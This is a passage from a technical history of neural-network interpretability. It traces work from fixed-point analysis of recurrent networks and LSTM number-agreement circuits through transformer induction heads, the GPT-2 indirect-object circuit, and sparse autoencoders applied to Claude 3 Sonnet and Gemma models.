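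The system therefore has two stable states with a boundary between them, so it can store one bit. Running the system would never reveal the saddle point, because the state moves away from it.

Sussillo and Barak then trained a 1,000-unit network to hold three bits. Each of three inputs sent occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to keep the sign of the last pulse. The search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they strengthened a pulse gradually from 0 to 1, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally switched to the next memory.

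That last experiment changes the input but not the network's components, so it does not test a circuit. The networks also had no gates and did toy tasks. The lasting contribution was the method, which another team applied to LSTMs six years later.

### Cells that people could read

The first description of what the cells in a trained LSTM do came in June 2015, 18 years after LSTMs were first used. This was two years after the speech record and a year before Google Translate switched to LSTMs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by each cell's value and looked for patterns. One cell's value was high at the start of a line and fell until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments,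 or had values that rose with the depth of indentation.

Karpathy and colleagues cut the training text into stretches of 100 characters, so no error signal spanned a longer distance, but the quotation cell kept track of quotations of about 230 characters. They guess that it learned on short quotations and generalised. They also found forget gates that stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so the corresponding cells stored their values almost perfectly.

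The studies of single cells never changed a cell to see what happened, and they showed only the cells that made sense. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) objected that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from looking at single cells, and that the method becomes less useful as networks grow.

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported an intervention on a variant LSTM in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained the model, which had 4,096 units, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to its state to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. Nearly all the classifier's weight fell on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88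 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 during text generation, the network wrote glowing reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints. This is good evidence that the unit affects the tone of the output. They didn't work out which components set the unit or how the network gets from "didn't fit" to a low value, so they didn't identify a circuit.

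By 2018 other groups were editing states too. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to read the subject's number from an LSTM's states, then used them to correct the states during difficult sentences, which sharply improved the network's accuracy on verbs. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, changed translations in predictable ways by altering single neurons. Neither study traced how the information got into the states.

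### The number-agreement circuit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) traced how an LSTM performs one grammatical skill, matching a verb to its subject in number. They took an existing LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units, and gave it sentence openings such as "The boys near the car", where the next word should be "greet" rather than "greets". The network passes if it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and reran the tests.

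Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "small" means a drop of under 10.

| Sentence | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | small | small |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | small |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | small | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | small |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | small | 54.0 |

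Unit 776 stores plural subjects and unit 988 singular ones. Their gates behave much as in the invented table above. The input gate opens at the subject and largely closes afterwards, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. The weights from these units to the output also separate singular verb forms from plural ones.

The network still handles short sentences after the ablations because it has a second, cruder system. Ten other units record the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Removing them hurt performance on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. In "the boys near the car", these units would record the singular "car" instead of the plural "boys", and the team suspected that some of the network's mistakes occur when they override the more accurate units.

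The gates on units 776 and 988 need a signal that the subject's verb is still to come. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from all the units how deeply nested each word is in the sentence's grammar. Unit 1150 was among the units that mattered most. Its value stays high from subject to verb, even across a relative clause, and then drops. Its weights to the forget gates of 776 and 988 are the most positive those gates receive, and its weights to their input gates are strongly negative. While 1150 is active, both units therefore keep what they have stored and ignore new nouns.

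This is the first tested circuit for an LSTM, though the interventions support some parts of it better than others. Ablation confirms the number units directly. Unit 1150 did not stand out when the team ablated units one at a time. Ablating it together with the other syntax units reduced accuracy on most of the hard sentences, but that test can't separate its effect from theirs. The claim that unit 1150 controls the gates rests on reading the weights. Nobody in 2019 tested this directly by cutting its connections to the gates and checking whether "cars" then overwrote "boy". The key findings held when the team retrained the model from other random starting points.

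This standard is at least as strict as the one applied to the convolutional network circuit of March 2020, where most of the evidence also came from weights. Causal accounts of LSTMs came 22 years after their first use, about six years after the 2013 speech record, and two and a half years after Google Translate began switching to them.

### A line that adds up opinions

Three months later, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) extended fixed-point analysis to LSTMs in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs and three other recurrent architectures to classify reviews as favourable or not, then searched for states that barely change when the input is blank. They found about 500 in each network, close to a single curved line. Neutral words leave the state in place. "Great" pushes it towards one end of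 the line and "horrible" towards the other, and its final position determines the predicted label.

In symbols, the effect of a word k tokens later is approximately

λᵏ (ℓ · J x) r

where J x is the immediate push from the word x, ℓ measures how much of that push lies in the direction the network retains, r is the direction of the line, and λ is the fraction retained at each token. For the slowest direction the memory lasted on the order of 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.999. After a typical Yelp review of 175 words, 84 per cent of the first word's push would remain. With λ at 0.99 the figure would be 17 per cent. Nearly all the other directions fade much faster.

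The network is therefore mostly counting good and bad words. On film reviews, a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5 per cent and the LSTM scored 86.9, which fits this account. On Yelp the LSTM did better, scoring 95.1 per cent to the classifier's 93.4, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that it handled phrases like "not bad" in some way they hadn't found.

The account is more complete than the number circuit because it describes the whole state and covers four architectures. It does not count as a tested circuit, though, since the team never removed or altered anything inside the network. They did try using the approximation in place of the LSTM. It predicted the next state to within about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and it classified much worse than the LSTM.

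### Language had already moved on

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, 21 months before Lakretz and colleagues posted their number-agreement study. Google's BERT, a transformer, led the main language-understanding benchmarks in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before the study. Radford, one of the researchers who found the sentiment neuron, had also switched to transformers and was GPT-2's lead author. By July 2019, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used GPT-2 as its basic review generator and the older LSTM only when it needed a sentiment unit to set the tone.

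LSTMs were not replaced everywhere at once. In March 2019 Google put a new LSTM-based speech recogniser on its Pixel phones, so researchers found the circuit too late for language models, but while some products still used LSTMs. However, they found it in a research model far smaller than the one in Google Translate.

### What people did with LSTMs afterwards

Work on recurrent language networks continued along the same lines for a while. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) addressed the "not bad" problem with networks trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. These networks still had a line of fixed points, and each modifier pushed the state off it in directions that faded over about as many words as the modifier affects. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in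 Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the team that found the number units compared its LSTM with human readers. Only two units can carry number over a distance, so the LSTM should have trouble when one long dependency sits inside another. It fell below chance on such sentences, while people made similar errors but stayed above chance.

Later studies used recurrent networks as test cases for general ideas. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained GRUs, a simplified relative of the LSTM, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored each token at a different scale instead of in a different direction, much as the number 0.53 stores a 5 and a 3. Any single direction then mixes all the stored tokens, so tools that look for features as directions would miss them. Larger networks mostly gave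 each position its own directions. Fixed-point analysis is also still in use. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies it to text classifiers with many categories, where the line becomes a triangle for three classes and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more.

The most detailed work concerns an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A DeepMind team built the agent in 2019 from convolutional LSTMs, in which each cell is a grid matching the board and small filters compute the gates. It learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move.

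Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million weights. By probing its state, they could predict which way the agent would push a box up to 50 moves later, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the state to change the probe's reading changed the move accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 82.5 per cent when success with any alternative direction was enough and moves that obviously jam a box were excluded. The agent also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave its plan time to develop.

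Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar probes and saw plans growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. They called this a form of search. Taufeeque and colleagues had leaned against calling it search, with low confidence, because they found no place where the network scored competing plans.

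Reading the weights largely settled whether the network compares alternative plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the network's state by hand and found 59 that hold the plan directly. A channel labelled "right" has high activity on each square from which a box or the agent will later move right. Filters between the channels shift that activity one square along, which extends the path. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path until it disappears, so a different route can win. Where two routes compete for a square, the channels suppress each other and the stronger one survives. The network therefore compares alternatives square by square, without ever scoring a whole plan.

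The tests are much more thorough than those of 2019, though 21 channels still have no label. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Removing the filters that make two directions compete left both routes active at once. Multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 one. The team found the same kinds of filter in four more networks trained from scratch.

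This success is partly due to the choice of network. The state of a convolutional LSTM is a stack of maps, so researchers could view its memory as pictures and its weights as small grids, much as they had with InceptionV1. The state of an LSTM that reads text has no such spatial layout, and nobody has described one of these networks in comparable detail.

Research on an architecture continues after it is displaced, and some of the best results come then. But the research moves to small networks, chosen because they are convenient to study or because the question is general, such as whether a network can learn to plan. The recurrent state also matters again because state-space models have one. There is no longer any prospect of explaining the LSTMs that the public used. Researchers released tools such as RNNVis and a fixed-point finder, but these suited research models, and nobody seems to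 have published a circuit for the system behind Google Translate. LSTMs still have not reached the general-tooling milestone 29 years after first use, and there is now little reason for anyone to pursue it.

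## Transformers from 2017 to 2023: from attention maps to the first circuits

An LSTM that reads "The boys near the car" has to carry the plural subject forward word by word until it reaches the verb. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and uses attention to pass information directly between tokens. Attention also produces a table of how much information each token received from every other token. Researchers could easily print this table, and for the first few years they mostly argued about how much it explained.

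### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head works in four steps.

1. Multiply every token's numbers by three learned grids of weights. This gives each token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the token needs, the key what it can be matched on, and the value what it passes on.
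2. Compare the current token's query with every available key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. Divide each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key.
3. Turn these scores into weights with softmax, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. The weights are then positive and sum to 1.
4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into grids Q, K and V, this is

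output = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_k ) V

Without the division in step 2, keys with many dimensions tend to give large scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradient used for training almost disappears.

Suppose an attention head is computing its output for the last token of "The boys near the car", and its values encode grammatical number as +1 for plural and −1 for singular (the figures are invented).

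| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 3 | 0.778 | +1 | +0.778 |
| near | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0.105 | −1 | −0.105 |

The head outputs +0.673, which favours "greet". The weight column is one row of the attention map.

The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer, with keys of 64 numbers. A feed-forward layer of 2,048 neurons, which researchers call an MLP, sat between attention layers and applied the same weights to each token separately. Language models such as GPT-2 also prevent each token's attention from using later tokens, which include the one the model has to predict.

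Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and their appendix included attention maps in which some heads seemed to follow sentence structure. By a generous reading, the paper that introduced the transformer also gave the first description of its inner workings.

Adoption took a little longer. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google's BERT took the lead on language-understanding benchmarks that October. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) calls the transformer the state of the art for many mainstream language tasks. This report uses October 2018 as the adoption date, though Google only added BERT to its search engine a year later.

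### Reading BERT

BERT's success prompted a wave of studies nicknamed "BERTology". Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT's attention heads one at a time in *What Does BERT Look At?* Some heads attended with high accuracy from a verb to its direct object, from a noun to its determiner, or from a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person. Many others attended to separator tokens, to tokens a fixed distance away, or broadly to the whole sentence.

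Other groups used probes, keeping BERT's weights fixed and training a classifier on each layer's activations to recover properties such as parts of speech. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that parts of speech became recoverable first, followed by sentence structure, named entities, the roles of participants, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Older language software ran these steps in much the same order. The order was looser on individual sentences, and an early prediction, such as a word's part of speech, sometimes changed once later layers represented more of the meaning.

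*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains that a probe's high score may mean either that the activations are rich in information or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself. None of these results involved changing BERT's internals to see whether its output changed.

### Whether attention explains anything

In 2019 researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a network's answers. The experiments in the two main papers used LSTMs with an attention layer on top, a common design before transformers, rather than transformers themselves.

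Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions. Their experiments mostly contradicted both expectations. On film reviews, the rank agreement between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. One network judged a review negative while attending heavily to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then constructed weights that shifted attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output for that review by only 0.006.

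The LSTM below the attention layer probably accounts for much of this. By the time the model applies attention, each word's state already contains information about its neighbours. For example, if every word's state holds −2 for "negative", any attention weights that sum to 1 return −2. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that handled each word on its own, agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65.

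Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation even if others exist.

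"Attention is not not Explanation" first replaced an LSTM's learned attention weights with equal ones. On a news-sorting task, the score (F1, where 1 is perfect) only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there and the task couldn't show whether attention explains predictions. The paper also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently but predict similarly. On an anaemia diagnosis task, however, the weights from the network trained to attend differently did just as well as the LSTM's.

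The test with the simpler network is good evidence that attention weights carry information about which words matter, but weaker evidence that a particular prediction depended on them. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested this dependence more directly by deleting the largest attention weight, which left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. *Attention, please!* (2021), a survey, reports that attention mattered much more in tasks that compare two texts, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) examined tasks where the weights did agree with other importance measures and concluded that showing people the weights did not increase justified trust. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

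### Rewriting the transformer as a sum

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They asked which parts of a transformer a person could follow exactly. They studied models with no MLPs and at most two layers, and showed how to write these models as a sum of separate paths from input to output.

Three facts about the architecture make this possible. The residual stream is a sum. The heads in a layer don't interact, so an attention layer's output is simply the sum of what each head writes. And each head does two separable jobs, which show up when its output at token i is written as

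output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at token j, W_V is the matrix that produces values, W_O is the matrix that writes the result back to the stream, and A_ij is the attention weight. The combination of query and key weights (the QK circuit) determines where the head reads. The combination W_O W_V (the OV circuit) determines how what it reads affects the output. If a researcher records the attention pattern and holds it fixed, the rest of the computation in these small models is a weighted sum.

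A model with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". Elhage and colleagues read these rules off the weights and found a characteristic error. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", the OV circuit handles "keep" and "mind", and no single head can take all three words into account at once.

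Even this simplest case is hard to grasp in full, because the complete OV table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens.

With two layers, heads can work together, because a second-layer head can build its query, key or value from a first-layer head's output. This partly resolves the 2019 dispute. The attention map of a head that acts alone means roughly what it appears to mean, but maps can mislead when one head's output determines where another attends, as with the induction head.

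### An induction head, token by token

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should predict "sat". The pair of heads works as follows, again with invented scores.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "sat" now also contains "the token before me was *cat*".
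2. At the final "cat", an induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches the record "previous token: *cat*".
3. It compares this query with the key at every position. In the table, a match scores 8 and anything else scores 0.
4. It reads the identity of the token it attends to, "sat", and raises the score for that token as the next word.

| Position | Token | Record of previous token | Score | Attention weight |
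|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | cat | The | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | sat | cat | 8 | 0.9973 |
| 4 | on | sat | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | the | on | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | mat | the | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | . | mat | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | The | . | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | cat | The | 0 | 0.0003 |

Without the previous-token head, no key matches, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly at 1/9 per token and the prediction is lost. The attention maps alone would not reveal this dependence, because the previous-token head looks trivial and the induction head's map shows "cat" attending to "sat" with no sign of the earlier "cat" that made the match. Gradients would not reveal it either. At an attention weight of 0.9973, a slight increase in the score changes the weight by only about 0.003 per unit, so a saliency map would assign almost no importance to the first "cat".

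Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of English can't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also found the expected matching and copying structure in the weights. They later corrected one diagram after finding a bug in their software. Some induction heads in the model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit had more parts than they first thought.

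In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They studied 34 models during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

In models with two or more layers, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The gap in prediction error between the 50th and 500th token grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-log unit of error) and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the end of a repeated "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley"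 had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because models learn at that moment to combine layers in general. To test the link, they altered the architecture so that each token's key could mix in the key of the token before it, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally never develop much in-context learning, developed it with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. For their largest models, they had only correlations, without ablations.

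*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head from language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced them to guessing on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within 19 dimensions of its weight space during training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

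The transformer's first tested circuit came in December 2021, four and a half years after the architecture's first use and just over three years after BERT, by the same lenient standard that dates the convolutional circuit to March 2020. If an ablation is required, the date is March 2022. In both cases the circuit was in small research models, at a time when companies were already selling access to GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

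### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The next large result concerned a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The researchers gave it sentences such as "After Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, measured in logits, the numbers a model produces before turning them into probabilities.

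Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching can't separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads, because everything downstream changes too. They therefore introduced path patching:

1. Run the sentence, and run a version with three unrelated names in place of the originals. Save the activations.
2. Choose a head and a destination, such as the final scores.
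3. Run the original sentence again, but let the destination receive the head's output from the altered version. Do not let the change pass through any other head on the way.
4. Measure how far the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks.
5. Repeat for every head. Then make the important heads the new destination and look for whatever feeds them.

The procedure led to 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, the subject is "John" and the last word is "to".

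| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | mark the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | read that mark and turn the name movers away from "John" |
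| Name-mover heads | "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | "to" | attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | "to" | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

So the algorithm is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. For the three name movers, they passed the residual stream at a name through the head's OV weights and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, one indicating which name to avoid and a stronger one indicating which position to avoid.

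Researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all the name movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who removes a head and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

### How complete the circuit is

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head is handling, but not the fact that it is handling one. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's score gap. Yet a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model, missing its score gap by 0.1 instead of 0.46. Matching the model's performance is therefore not enough to show that an account is complete.

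They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects, which should be equal if the circuit is complete. The effects were about equal when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what GPT-2 small does on these sentences, and nobody could say what, because the worst sets mixed heads from several classes.

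The MLPs are another gap in the explanation. Wang and colleagues kept them active throughout, and the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed.

In a February 2023 note attached to the Elhage and colleagues article, Olah pointed out that Wang and colleagues' analysis covers only a narrow set of sentences. Wang and colleagues had used their own circuit to find one weakness. When they added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Even on ordinary prompts, the model's accuracy may depend on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as 79.7 per cent. The 99.3 per cent reported in 2022 is how often the model scored "Mary" above "John", and its average probability for the right name was 49 per cent, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. A circuit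 built to explain the gap between the two names' scores could still leave many failures unexplained.

The paper appeared in November 2022, almost four years after the release of GPT-2 and the same month as ChatGPT. GPT-2 small has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, found that only some of the heads affecting the output attended to the two names.

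### Dictionaries for neurons, and a shared library

None of this work addressed the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues had mostly failed to make sense of individual neurons. The prevailing explanation was superposition, which Cammarata disputed in 2026. The proposed remedy was the sparse autoencoder, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried on toy data in 2022.

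In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The method needs no labelled data and far less computation than training the original model. The features scored higher than those of comparable methods when a language model tried to describe them, and they let the team locate the causes of a behaviour more precisely. In October, Anthropic broke down a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons into thousands of features. Both teams studied research models, and work on models used in products came later.

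The tools also spread. Anthropic's researchers could access the activations of models of any size through an internal program, Garcon, but outsiders could not use it. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 framework, wrote an open library called EasyTransformer, which he later renamed TransformerLens. Wang and colleagues also released their code under the name Easy-Transformer. Nanda's library loads a published model, rewrites its weights into a standard layout with each head kept separate, and names every intermediate value.

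That convenience depends on the standard layout. Someone has to write the conversion for each new family of models, and if a model has no heads or attention patterns, the parts of the layout meant for them stay empty.

### What the tools take for granted

Four properties of the transformer make these methods work. An architecture that drops one of them disables particular tools and leaves others usable.

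1. **The residual stream is additive.** Splitting the final score into contributions from each head relies on this. So does the logit lens of 2020, which Rai and colleagues describe as multiplying the stream at a middle layer by the model's output weights to see which next token it favours so far. The property is already slightly idealised. The 2017 transformer rescales the whole stream after each addition, while GPT-2 rescales only the copy that a layer reads. If a new architecture multiplied contributions together, the split would fail. Suppose two parts add 4 and 1 and a later step squares the total. The result is 25, but the parts alone give 16 and 1, and the remaining 8 belongs to neither. Activation patching would survive, because it only compares complete runs.

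2. **Heads are separable.** Ablating one head, patching its path or testing whether it copies names all require it to have an output of its own. If an architecture mixed the heads in a non-linear step before writing to the stream, researchers could only remove or patch the layer as a whole. Grouped-query attention is a milder case. Its heads still write separately, but patching one shared key disturbs several of them.

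3. **The attention pattern is readable.** Attention maps need a table of weights, and so does the standard test for induction heads, which checks whether a head attends to the token that followed last time. An architecture that folds earlier tokens into a running summary may never compute such a table. Repeated random tokens would still show that the model can do induction, and ablation might find the component responsible, but nobody could look up where it was reading. Researchers later took the same tasks to Mamba, a state-space model, under exactly these conditions.

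4. **Information moves between tokens only through attention.** Wang and colleagues could trace "Mary" backwards by searching heads because nothing else carries a name from one word to another. The altered keys in the induction experiment break this rule in a small way. They pass information forward by one token without any head doing it, so a search for the previous-token head in the one-layer model would find nothing, even though the model performs induction. In an architecture with a recurrent state or a convolution beside its attention, path patching between heads would return a circuit with a piece missing. Researchers would have to patch the other channel as well, token by token.

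Probes and sparse autoencoders need only recorded activations, so researchers could still run them after any of these changes, but they would need a sensible place to record. In a transformer, the residual stream at a given token holds everything the later layers can read at that position. In a recurrent network, some of that information is in the recurrent state, where a feature may not be a fixed direction, as in the small GRUs that stored each token at a different scale.

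## Transformers from 2024 to 2026: tools for deployed models

At the start of 2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only to small language models. They did not know whether the method would work on the far larger models the public was using. It might be too expensive, or it might not split the models' activity into anything readable.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic was selling at the time. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

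The method works as it did on the toy network, except for a change to the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is the value of slot i, and dᵢ is the direction that slot decodes to. If the penalty left out the length of dᵢ, the SAE could halve every value and double the length of every direction, rebuilding the same activity with half the penalty.

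To test a feature's label, the team first checked whether it fit the text that activated the feature. They then clamped the feature, fixing its value high or low while the model ran. One feature activated on code containing the misspelled variable "rihgt", and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team gave Claude correct code and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the result the code would have had without the bug. Another feature activated on functions that add. With that feature clamped high, Claude reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explained that the function computed a sum.

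These experiments are good evidence that SAEs can find features with predictable effects in a deployed model, but they explain much less about Sonnet as a whole. The dictionaries covered only one layer and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations they reconstructed, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never activated over 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that did.

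Features for rare concepts are harder to find. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets its own feature depends on how often it appears in the training data. By their rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

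### Dictionaries that outsiders can run

Anthropic published its findings about Sonnet but not the model's weights, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiments. Google DeepMind released the first large public suite of SAEs, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024. It covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

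These SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which fixes the shrinkage seen in the toy network. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 1 stays 1, and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. The penalty depends on how many slots are active instead of how large their values are, so it doesn't push a true 1 down to 0.9.

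A dictionary only fits the model it was trained on, so Google's *Gemma Scope* page directs users of Gemma 2 to the 2024 suite and users of Gemma 3 to Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers ten models, a base version and a chat version at each of five sizes up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer, with dictionaries of up to about a million features at selected depths. The suite also includes transcoders, which researchers need for tracing circuits.

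Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to build the tools. That is over eleven times as many parameters as the ten Gemma models have in total.

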